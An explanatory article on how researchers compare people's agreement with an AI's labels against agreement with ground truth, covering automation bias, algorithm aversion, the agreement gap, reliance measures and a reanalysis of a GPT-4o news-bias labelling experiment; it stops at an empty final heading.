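# Agreement with an AI's Judgement Versus Ground Truth When Explanations Are Shown

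## What are ground truth, AI explanations and automation bias?

People who label texts, photographs or medical scans often see an AI's suggested answer before they settle on their own, and many systems also explain the suggestion. Researchers can compare the person's final answer with the AI judgement, which is the label the AI gave, and with the ground truth, or reference label, which is the label the researchers treat as correct when they score answers. These comparisons can give different results when the AI judgement differs from the reference label, and working out why a person sided with the AI then takes some care.

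In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online workers in the United States to label short news snippets Left, Center or Right. Workers first labelled each snippet alone (the unaided answer). They then saw it again with a label and reasons from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and answered a second time. The reference label for one of these snippets was Center, but GPT-4o labelled it Right in the version with a one-sentence explanation.

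A worker might pick Center, read the AI's sentence, reread the text and change the answer to Right. That worker would now agree with the AI and disagree with the ground truth. The AI may have misled the worker, or the ground truth label may not fit this snippet. A different worker might have picked Right from the start, in which case the AI changed nothing. One actual participant wrote, "Now that I see its perspective, the reasoning makes sense." Another followed the AI's reasoning but still rejected its conclusion.

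### Where reference labels come from

"Ground truth" is usually less reliable than it sounds. Somebody had to make the label, and their method affects how it can be wrong.

In the news experiment, each article's reference label was the political leaning that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, assigns to its publisher. This method takes little work and is easy to reproduce, but the label describes the outlet rather than the individual article, and a right-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report of a court ruling. As a check, two trained researchers labelled all 60 articles themselves. One matched the publisher's label on 54 articles and the other on 49. Center was more common in both researchers' labels than in the publisher labels, so most of the disagreement was about how much slant an article needs before it counts as slanted.

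A label can also come from a single expert. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) examined DeepSleep, an AI that looks for arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in sleep recordings. Several human scorers labelled its training data, but only one labelled each sample, so each label reflects that scorer's habits. In the study's tests, one expert marked far more arousals than the others. If that expert had been the only scorer of a recording, all the extra marks would have become its ground truth. The researchers judged the AI's performance against a consensus of experts instead.

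A majority vote reduces the influence of any one annotator's habits, but it doesn't remove the disagreement between annotators. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators independently scored 168 images, and on average two annotators gave an image exactly the same score only 58% of the time. Some were stricter than others, with mean scores ranging from 0.82 to 1.26. A majority label records the winning answer but not how close the vote was.

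An expert panel is the most laborious way to establish ground truth. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents grade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a five-step scale. Each worked alone, without seeing the older public labels, the AI's predictions or the other readers' grades. If all three grades were clearly on the healthy side or all were clearly on the diseased side, that settled the label. The readers discussed the remaining images in a meeting. Even these trained readers agreed poorly before the meeting. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.18 on the full five-step scale. Some X-rays probably don't contain a clear answer. Another problem arises when an AI has learned from the same faulty labels that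 are later used to score its users, because a person who copies its mistakes is then counted as correct.

### What counts as an explanation

In this field, an explanation is whatever the system shows to justify the AI's judgement. Language models have made written reasons very common. For their collection of news articles, Wang and colleagues used one-sentence explanations averaging 27 words and three-point explanations averaging 82. For an article about Juneteenth, the longer explanation cited the article's factual account of the holiday's history and its educational tone, while the shorter one mostly noted that the article lacked a strong political bias. A reader can check reasons like these against the article.

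It is harder for the reader to check whether the written reasons describe how the model reached its label. The model generates them as text, just as it generates the label. In the news experiment, the researchers requested the short and long explanations separately, and the two requests produced different labels for 8 of the 60 articles. The snippet in the opening example was one of these, and GPT-4o labeled it Center when giving the longer explanation.

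Other explanations mark the parts of the input that counted most towards a classifier's output, by highlighting words in a text or overlaying a heatmap on an image. In the knee study, participants saw a heatmap made with Grad-CAM, a technique that colours the regions of the X-ray that contributed most to the network's prediction. A heatmap shows where to look, but the reader still has to work out what is wrong with the bone there. A system can also show similar examples, which are earlier cases with known labels that the model treats as close to the present one. The person then judges how similar they are.

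Many systems show a confidence score next to the explanation. The score gives no reason for the answer, and it can be easy to misread. Baltay and colleagues calculated theirs as |2p − 1|, where p is the model's output probability. A probability of 0.5, which favors neither answer, appears as 0%, and a probability of 0.9 appears as 80%. A participant could easily mistake that 80% for the chance that the AI is right.

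### Automation bias

The worry that people follow machines too readily long predates language models and comes from research on cockpits and other control rooms. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 study in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots followed it, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Mosier and colleagues later described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the cue instead of checking for themselves.

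*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

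The students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges never would. On six events the aid then gave no prompt at all, and on another six it gave a false instruction that the instruments contradicted. This set-up separates two kinds of error:

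- An **omission error** happens when a person misses a problem because the system missed it. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.
- A **commission error** happens when a person follows a false suggestion without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information. Students with the aid did this on 3.92 of the six occasions on average, and nearly a quarter of them did it every time. There is no comparison figure, since nobody can obey an aid they don't have.

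Blind faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain these results, because the students thought it was right about 82% of the time, when its true reliability was 94%. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it, but the aid also led to errors that people working alone hardly ever made.

Both errors also occur in labelling. If an AI marks a diseased knee as healthy and the annotator accepts the label, that is close to an omission error, because nothing alerted the annotator to look again. If the AI marks a healthy knee as diseased and the annotator accepts that label, it is a commission error. In the news task the AI labels every snippet, so accepting a wrong label is nearly always a commission error.

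Researchers now use the term automation bias broadly, for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information, including one's own correct judgement. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use much the same definition. Over-reliance is the outcome of accepting an AI judgement that is wrong by the reference label, and it can occur without automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term automation bias only when contradicting evidence is available. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing available contradicts it has made an error, but has not shown automation bias. They call the bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong when people know about it and follow the system anyway. They consider the weak form something like negligence, and worry more about the strong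 form because it involves deferring to the machine.

### The opposite tendency

People also ignore machines they would do better to follow. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, participants forecast outcomes such as the success of business-school students or the number of airline passengers leaving each US state, then chose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as large in the airline task.

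In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether people first saw the model at work. In each one, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of people who had seen it beat the human forecaster, although in one study the difference for that group was not statistically significant. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in the human after seeing larger ones.

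In a labelling study, algorithm aversion would appear as under-reliance, where annotators reject AI judgements that match the reference label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias in the Loop* that task difficulty and a person's knowledge of AI affect whether automation bias or algorithm aversion prevails. The same group of annotators can show both, so their average rate of agreement with the AI could look reasonable even if some people accept nearly everything and others resist correct advice.

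### Three reasons for siding with the AI

The earlier snippet had the reference label Center and the AI label Right. If a researcher knows only that the worker's final answer was Right, the worker could have arrived at it in three ways.

The AI may have influenced the worker, who had another answer in mind and changed it on seeing the label, the explanation or both. This influence includes automation bias, but a person can also change their mind because the AI pointed out something real in the text. Alternatively, the worker may already have thought the snippet leaned right and would have given the same answer without the AI. Such prior agreement is common. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 61.3% of the unaided answers matched the AI label, which the worker had not yet seen. Finally, the reference label may be faulty. In that case the snippet does lean right, but the publisher's rating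 doesn't fit it, so a correct answer is scored as a mistake. A faulty label can occur together with either of the other two reasons, for example when the AI leads a worker to change an answer that was wrong to begin with.

An agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish people who gave in to the AI from those who independently reached the same decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias this way, as the percentage of decisions that matched the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong. Agreement was 58.9% with the AI alone and 56.6% with added explanations about fairness, a difference that was not statistically significant.

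The distinction matters for data labelling. In pre-annotation, a common workflow, an AI proposes labels and people correct them, and the results often train further AI systems. Beck and colleagues warn that errors the human reviewers miss end up in the next generation of models. Annotators' approval is valuable evidence if they would have chosen the same labels anyway, but it adds less independent evidence than it seems to if they agree because the AI influenced them. And if the reference labels are faulty, a project that discards annotators for disagreeing with them may be losing its best annotators. Checking the annotators against one another won't necessarily help, since Beck and colleagues point out that people who have seen the same suggestions can agree because they share the same mistakes.

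Human review of AI decisions has the same problem. Romeo and Conti noted in 2025 that European Union law emphasizes human oversight without adequately addressing automation bias. A reviewer who approves almost everything may be rubber-stamping, or may be carefully checking a system that is almost always right, and we can't tell which from the approval rate. Adding a second reviewer may not solve this. In another of Skitka's simulator experiments, pairs of students made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone, and instructions to verify every prompt didn't help either. Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed the events that the aid had missed.

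## How is agreement with an AI compared with agreement with ground truth?

An approval rate only compares people's answers with the AI's. When every item also has a reference label, researchers can calculate the agreement gap, which is the share of final answers that match the AI minus the share that match the reference label. A positive gap means that people's final answers matched the AI more often than the ground truth, and a negative gap means the opposite.

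### Calculating the agreement gap

In a hypothetical example, an annotator labels 100 news snippets Left, Center or Right after seeing an AI's label for each. The AI matches the reference label on 80 snippets, and the annotator gives that same label on 70 of them. On the 20 snippets where the AI is wrong, the annotator gives the AI's label 12 times, the reference label 5 times and the remaining label 3 times. In total, the annotator agrees with the AI on 82 snippets and with the reference on 75, a gap of 7 percentage points.

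The 70 shared answers count towards both totals, so they cancel out in the subtraction. This is true however many of the AI's correct labels the annotator matches, because any answer that matches a correct label also matches the ground truth. The whole gap of 7 (12 minus 5) comes from the AI's 20 errors.

The general formula needs four quantities:

- *a* is the share of all items on which the AI matches the reference (0.80 in the example).
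- *s* is the share of those items on which the person gives the shared answer (0.875).
- *w* is the share of the other items on which the person gives the AI's answer (0.60).
- *c* is the share of those same other items on which the person gives the reference answer (0.25).

Agreement with the AI = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Agreement with the reference = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Agreement gap = (1 − *a*) × (*w* − *c*)

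For the imaginary annotator this gives 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.07, the same 7 points.

The formula is simpler with only two labels, such as healthy and diseased. Anyone who rejects a wrong AI label must give the reference label, so *c* equals 1 − *w* and the gap is (1 − *a*) × (2*w* − 1). The gap is positive only if people follow more than half of the AI's errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort two-label decisions into correct and wrong "adherence" (following the AI) and correct and wrong "overrides". In their terms, the gap is wrong adherence minus correct overrides. With three or more labels, the gap can be positive even if people follow fewer than half of the errors, because some of their other answers match neither the AI nor the reference.

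### Reading the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. Suppose our annotator switches to a better AI, which makes only 5 errors in 100, and now accepts every label without reading the snippets. The gap still falls from 7 points to 5. If the AI made 40 errors, accepting every label would produce a gap of 40 points. A study that compares two AIs by their gaps therefore needs to report *w* and *c* as well, or readers may attribute a smaller gap to careful checking when the AI simply made fewer errors.

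Agreement with the AI is, on its own, an even weaker measure of how well people did. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only correct ones, so the agreement gap could be anywhere from −33.3 to +33.3 points.

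A wider gap between agreement with the AI and accuracy doesn't necessarily mean worse work. If an AI is right on 80% of items in a two-label task, an annotator who accepts a random 60% of its labels and reverses the rest will be 56% accurate, a gap of 4 points. If the annotator instead accepts a random 90%, accuracy rises to 74% and the gap widens to 16 points, though the annotator is no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that in tests of explanations, an explanation can raise accuracy merely because people accept more of a fairly good AI's advice.

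Finally, a positive gap can arise without any influence from the AI, through prior agreement or faulty reference labels. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the workers' unaided answers already matched the AI's labels more often than the reference labels. To measure influence, researchers have to compare the final gap with the gap in the unaided answers. Here is the imaginary annotator again, this time with unaided answers included:

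| Snippets | Annotator's answer | Unaided | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | The shared AI and reference label | 55 | 70 |
| AI right (80) | Another label | 25 | 10 |
| AI wrong (20) | The AI's label | 8 | 12 |
| AI wrong (20) | The reference label | 9 | 5 |
| AI wrong (20) | The remaining label | 3 | 3 |

The annotator's unaided answers matched the AI's labels on 63 snippets and the reference on 64, a gap of −1. After the annotator saw the AI's labels, the gap was +7, a change of 8 points. Accuracy also rose, from 64% to 75%, because seeing the labels led the annotator to correct more answers than they got newly wrong. Another annotator could have the same final gap of +7 without being influenced by the AI, if they gave the AI's answer on 12 of its errors and the reference answer on 5 before seeing any advice, and then changed nothing.

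### Finding out what people would have answered alone

The most direct way to get an unaided answer is to ask for one before showing the AI's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend this first answer because it shows whether the person already agreed with the AI. They also see an ethical difference between a person who gives up the right answer because of the AI and one who would have been wrong anyway. Most researchers who study these questions now ask for a first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used designs with two or more steps. The proportion is probably lower in the field as a whole, because they selected studies by their measures, and several of those measures require an unaided answer.

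Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's can change how they respond to its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings they don't make a separate decision before seeing the AI's advice. Committing to an answer also makes people think about the item, which is why some designers use this step to reduce over-reliance. A before-and-after experiment could therefore show less influence than the same AI would have in ordinary pre-annotation, where annotators see its label from the start.

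Rereading an item can also change a person's judgement without any AI advice. One worker in the news experiment first took the phrase "horrors of slavery" as a sign of left-wing bias, but wrote that "after rereading it, I think it is mostly objective". The worker could see an AI label and explanation by then, so either the rereading or the AI could have caused the change of mind. A group that reread the snippets without AI would help to separate the two effects, but both groups in this experiment saw AI advice.

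The workers also saw the label and the explanation together, so either could have caused their changes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a design that reveals the advice in stages, which separates the effect of the AI's prediction from the additional effect of its explanation within the same decision.

Researchers can avoid asking for an unaided first answer by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI. Apart from chance differences between the groups, any difference in their answers is an effect of the AI. This design measures the average effect but can't identify whose answers the AI changed. Suppose 40% of the unaided group and 60% of the AI group choose a particular wrong label. The AI may have moved 20% of people towards that label and nobody away from it, or it may have moved 30% towards it and 10% away.

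The same design works for explanations if one group sees the AI's answer alone, the other sees the same answer with an explanation, and everything else about the advice stays the same. In the news experiment, some of the AI's labels differed between the short and long explanations, so Wang and colleagues treat the difference between the groups as the combined effect of the label and explanation.

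In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the AI, in random order. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as eyesight or general carefulness. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students with no medical training grade the same 50 knee X-rays in two sessions 28 days apart. Some had the AI in the first session and the rest in the second. The break was meant to let memories of the images fade. The researchers also tested whether the AI's effect depended on which session it came in, which would suggest a carry-over effect. They found no sign of one (p = 0.554), though a study with 51 people could easily miss a modest effect.

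In the AI session, the students also answered each X-ray question before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers could compare these answers with the ones from the session without AI, to see whether the different screens and questions had themselves changed the students' performance. They could also compare each student's answers just before and just after the advice. For this they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. Answers that stayed right or stayed wrong don't affect the result.

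A crossover study is weaker if everyone does the tasks in the same order. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Because the AI always came second, practice could account for some of the improvement. The two-week interval matters too, since an expert may well estimate the same image differently on another day even without an AI.

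### When people get used to the AI

All of these designs become harder to interpret if people's behaviour changes as they use the AI. They might check less after a long run of correct labels, or start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They separate four effects at any given point in a study:

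- The **immediate effect** compares people who are seeing the AI's advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The **habituation effect** compares people who have had advice on every decision so far with people who are seeing it for the first time.
- The **global effect** compares people who have always had advice with people who have never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
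- The **skilling effect** compares people who have just lost the AI after using it throughout with people who never had it. A negative effect would suggest that their own skills had deteriorated.

Many trials randomly show or hide the AI's advice on each item, so each person answers both with and without it. But an annotator who has grown careless on the items with advice may stay careless on the items without it. The "unaided" answers are then not a clean baseline, and Wang and Baiocchi show that the estimated effect can be biased. If researchers randomise people instead, they can estimate the global effect but can't break it into its parts. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout, others no AI at all, and the rest an AI that appears or disappears at different times. This "stepped double wedge" design makes all four effects measurable, but it gives less precise estimates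 or needs more participants.

### Measures of reliance

Once researchers have an unaided answer, an AI judgement and a final answer, they can mark each as right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Schemmer and colleagues use only the four in which either the person or the AI starts out right, but not both. The numbers in brackets come from the table of the imaginary annotator's answers:

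- The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person changes to the right answer. This is correct AI reliance (15).
- The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person stays wrong. This is incorrect self-reliance (10).
- The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person stays right. This is correct self-reliance (5).
- The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person changes to the wrong answer. This is incorrect AI reliance (4).

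These counts give two rates. **Relative AI reliance** is the share of initial mistakes that the person corrects when the AI gives the right answer, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. **Relative self-reliance** is the share of initially correct answers that the person keeps when the AI gives a wrong one, here 5 out of 9, or 56%. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse.

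In the other four combinations, the person and the AI are both right or both wrong at the start. With two labels, this means they gave the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because a person who kept their answer after seeing the AI agree might have relied on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise notes that researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer and the advice match. Excluding these cases removes prior agreement from the measure, but it also hides one possible harm. An annotator who had some doubts about a wrong answer might have looked again if the AI hadn't agreed.

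Incorrect AI reliance is also the strict measure of automation bias. It counts cases where the unaided answer was right but the AI and the final answer were both wrong. Medical researchers call such a case a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% an earlier review found in other medical fields. Some of those cases may be ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions. The strict count is much lower than what most people would call over-reliance. The imaginary annotator accepted 12 wrong labels but had already chosen 8 of them without help, so the strict count is 4. With more than two labels, researchers should also check that the wrong final answer matches the AI's rather than being a third label.

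The denominator can matter as much as the count. Those 4 cases are 4% of all the snippets, which is how often the problem occurs in the work as a whole. They are also 44% of the 9 snippets on which the annotator was right and the AI was wrong, which is a measure of how easily the annotator gives way. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 studies reported over-reliance, but researchers do not agree on what the term means. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses it only for the strict cases, while other researchers count every wrong label that a person accepts.

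The **switching rate** doesn't require a reference label, so it doesn't separate switches to correct answers from switches to wrong ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times people switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times they had first disagreed with it. The imaginary annotator disagreed with the AI 37 times and switched 19 times (51%). Some researchers calculate it by counting any change of answer and dividing by all answers, which gives much lower figures. In the news experiment, workers changed 51 of 372 answers (14%), but they switched to the AI's label on 42 of the 144 answers where they had first disagreed with it (29%).

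When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The **weight of advice** is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. When the answer is a label, a person can't move halfway, so the average weight equals the switching rate as long as people either keep their first answer or take the AI's.

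Rosbach and colleagues discuss some problems with this measure. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It can also fall below 0 if a person moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they overshoot it. Some researchers cut such values off at 0 and 1, which can distort the average. An alternative formula uses absolute distances to keep every value between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If a pathologist lowers an estimate from 40% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%, the weight is −0.5 under the original formula and 0.25 under the alternative, which makes a rejection look like partial acceptance.

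Giving an AI's estimate a positive weight isn't necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, which they interpret as anchoring on the AI. But they note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable for honest advice that is independent of one's own estimate. To call the AI's influence excessive, researchers need a standard for how much influence its advice deserved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its standard the best performance achievable by combining the human's own prediction with the AI's recommendation.

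Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used a simpler test in a fact-checking experiment. Their AI gave the probability that a statement was true, and these probabilities were well calibrated, so about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Their answers moved towards the AI's, but they still gave it too little weight.

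### Correcting for chance

Two annotators can often agree by chance. Suppose a person and an AI each mark 90 of 100 X-rays as healthy. If they chose those X-rays at random, they would still agree on about 82 images, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 85% would then be only about 3 percentage points higher than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Here it is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. Fleiss' kappa extends this to several raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and can treat a confusion between Left and Right as worse than one between Left and Center. The two researchers who checked the news articles agreed with each other on 91.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and an alpha of 0.93. The alpha is higher because most of their disagreements were only one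 step apart.

Unbalanced labels can also inflate people's agreement with the ground truth. An expert panel regraded the knee X-rays, leaving 27 images with a clear answer, of which 21 showed disease. A student who called every knee diseased would have matched the panel on 77.8% of these images, but with a kappa of 0.

Kappa is useful alongside the agreement gap, but it can't replace the raw percentages used to calculate the gap. If the AI uses some labels more often than the reference does, chance agreement with the AI will differ from chance agreement with the reference. Answers on the items the AI got right then no longer cancel out when one kappa is subtracted from the other, so the difference can be positive or negative for reasons unrelated to the AI's errors.

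### Testing whether a trait or feature changes the AI's influence

A moderator is a factor that makes an effect larger or smaller. If trust in AI moderates the AI's influence, seeing the AI's answer changes trusting people's labels more than it changes other people's. Finding that trusting people agree with the AI more often doesn't show this, since they might have agreed with it more often before they saw its answers.

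Researchers usually test this with a regression that includes an interaction term. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "the answer matches the AI's label", the model is:

log odds of a match = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × trait + *b*₃ × (AI × trait) + person + item

"AI" is 1 if the person could see the AI's advice and 0 if not. Researchers can still check whether unaided answers match the AI's label, because they know what the AI would have shown. The coefficient *b*₂ describes how the trait relates to agreement when people work alone, and *b*₁ is the effect of seeing the AI's advice for someone whose trait score is 0. The interaction *b*₃ tests moderation because it describes how the AI's effect changes with the trait. If seeing the advice multiplies the odds of a match by 1.5 for people with low trust and by 3 for people with high trust, the ratio of these two odds ratios is 2.

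This is a mixed-effects model because its person and item terms are random effects. Some people agree with the AI more than others do on everything, and on some items almost everyone agrees with it. Twenty answers from one person are therefore less informative than one answer each from twenty people, and a model without these terms would understate the uncertainty in its estimates. Ideally, the model also lets the AI's effect vary from person to person, since otherwise the test of *b*₃ can still understate the uncertainty.

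A trait can predict accuracy without moderating the AI's effect. Suppose careful annotators get 80% of items right on their own and 86% with the AI, while careless annotators go from 60% to 66%. Careful annotators score 20 points higher in both conditions, but the AI adds 6 points for both groups. Careful annotators might also agree with a good AI more often, simply because both are usually right. A researcher who looked only at the answers given with the AI could easily mistake this agreement for trust in the AI.

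In this example, the gain in percentage points is the same for both groups, but the AI's effect measured in odds is larger for the careful group, with an odds ratio of 1.54 against 1.29. Researchers could therefore find moderation with a logistic model but none when comparing percentages. Neither result is wrong, but researchers should say which scale they mean, and it helps to give the percentages as well.

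The same test works for features of the AI and its explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations made people follow correct advice more than they made them follow incorrect advice. The interaction between the presence of an explanation and the correctness of the AI had a coefficient of 0.138 with a standard error of 0.165 (p = 0.404), so the study found no reliable difference. People rejected incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was also not a significant change. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The result doesn't rule out such a benefit, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of odds ratios runs from about 0.8 to 1.6.

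Researchers need to fit the model twice, once for agreement with the AI and once for agreement with the reference, because the results can differ. If trusting people follow more of the AI's correct labels and more of its errors, the first model may show strong moderation while the second shows little or none. If they mostly follow more of its correct labels, both models will show moderation. Wang and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models of final agreement with the AI, with random effects for participants and articles, but did not fit a matching model for agreement with the reference labels. The gap between the two kinds of agreement comes entirely from items where the AI is wrong, so analysing only those items tests it more directly, though this can leave few answers to analyse.

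Baltay and colleagues first tested whether each personality trait was associated with accuracy across both sessions, then used an interaction term to test whether the association was specific to the AI session. They used generalised estimating equations, which allow for repeated answers from the same student but include no random effect for the images, so the results apply most safely to those 50 X-rays. They ran the analysis separately for the old public labels and the expert panel's labels. The choice of reference label affects which answers count as accurate and which of the AI's judgements count as errors.

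## Do people end up closer to the AI than to the ground truth?

In the news experiment, workers who had seen GPT-4o's label and explanation agreed with the AI 71.8% of the time and with the reference label only 46.5% of the time. More than half of this gap existed before they saw the AI's answer, and the rest appeared afterwards.

### The news experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited their 124 workers in August 2024 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They picked 20 recent news stories, on subjects such as elections, public health and technology. For each story they took three snippets, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Each worker got one story at random and judged its three snippets in random order, for a total of 372 judgements. The workers didn't know that there was one snippet of each kind. Neither they nor GPT-4o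 saw the outlet's name, so both had to judge from the headline and a short passage of text.

Workers rated their confidence from 1 to 7 with each answer, and after the second answer they wrote a sentence or so on why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Half saw the one-sentence explanations, which averaged 25 words for these 60 snippets, and half saw the three-point ones, which averaged 54.

GPT-4o was not very good at this task. Its label matched the reference on 184 of the 372 judgements (49.5%), while random guessing would have matched about a third. The workers did about as well on their own, with 173 matches.

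Wang and colleagues don't report the agreement gap, but it is easy to work out from their counts:

| | Before seeing the AI's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 judgements: same as the AI | 228 (61.3%) | 267 (71.8%) |
| All 372 judgements: same as the reference | 173 (46.5%) | 173 (46.5%) |
| **Agreement gap** | **14.8 points** | **25.3 points** |
| AI matched the reference (184): same as both | 125 (67.9%) | 140 (76.1%) |
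| AI differed from the reference (188): same as the AI | 103 (54.8%) | 127 (67.6%) |
| AI differed from the reference (188): same as the reference | 48 (25.5%) | 33 (17.6%) |

Agreement with the AI rose by 10.5 points, while agreement with the reference labels did not change. Workers changed 19 answers from a mismatch with the reference to a match, and 19 from a match to a mismatch. Wang and colleagues round the final agreement with the reference to about 50% in their text, but their table of counts gives 173 matching answers both times.

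The total stayed flat because workers gained 15 matching answers where the AI matched the reference and lost 15 where it didn't. The gains and losses were equal because GPT-4o matched the reference about half the time. If workers had responded in the same way to an AI that matched it 80% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by about 5 points. The flat result therefore depends as much on this AI's accuracy as on how workers responded to it.

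### Why workers agreed with the AI before seeing its answer

The starting gap of nearly 15 points existed before anyone had seen the AI's label, so it can't be automation bias. On the 188 judgements where GPT-4o differed from the reference, workers on their own chose the AI's label 103 times, the reference label 48 times and the remaining label 37 times. People and the model apparently read the snippets in much the same way, and their reading often differed from the outlet's rating.

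Part of the reason is probably that workers and GPT-4o both tended to answer Center. Only a third of the snippets came from centrist outlets, but the accuracy figures for each label imply that workers answered Center about half the time and GPT-4o about 41% of the time. About half of GPT-4o's mismatches were snippets from left- or right-leaning outlets that it labeled Center. That label isn't unreasonable for a few dozen words of mostly factual reporting.

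The two trained researchers matched most of the outlets' ratings, which suggests that a careful reader can recover most of the reference labels from the text and that the labels weren't simply wrong. But the researchers may have known that each story came with one article of each kind, which would have made the labels easier to guess. So the workers and GPT-4o probably missed some slant that a trained reader would notice, and other snippets probably had little slant to find. We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these contributed.

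### What workers did when the AI disagreed with them

Workers later changed only 3 of the 228 unaided answers that matched the AI's label. The 144 that did not match are the more interesting cases.

In those cases, workers were no more likely to switch to the AI's label when it matched the reference (16 of 59 cases, 27%) than when it didn't (26 of 85 cases, 31%). In Wang and colleagues' regression, whether the AI matched the reference also had no significant effect on switching (p = 0.72).

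Automation bias in the strict sense was rarer. On 48 judgements, the worker's initial answer matched the reference label and the AI's did not. Workers gave up their right answer on 18 of these. The published counts don't show directly which label they chose instead, but the totals only add up if they switched to the AI's on 15 to 17 of the 18. This is 4% to 5% of all answers, but about a third of the 48 on which the error was possible.

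The workers scored 46.5%, less than the 49.5% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Either the worker or the AI had the reference label on 232 of the 372 judgements, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 62%.

In 119 written comments, workers gave much the same reasons as the AI. They wrote these after reading its explanation, so we can't tell whether they already had those reasons in mind. Some resisted, including one who complained that "AI doesn't understand nuance." Another thought the AI could view an article without bias when their own feelings about Donald Trump got in the way. That worker was deferring to the AI's supposed impartiality rather than being persuaded by something in the text.

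### Short and long explanations

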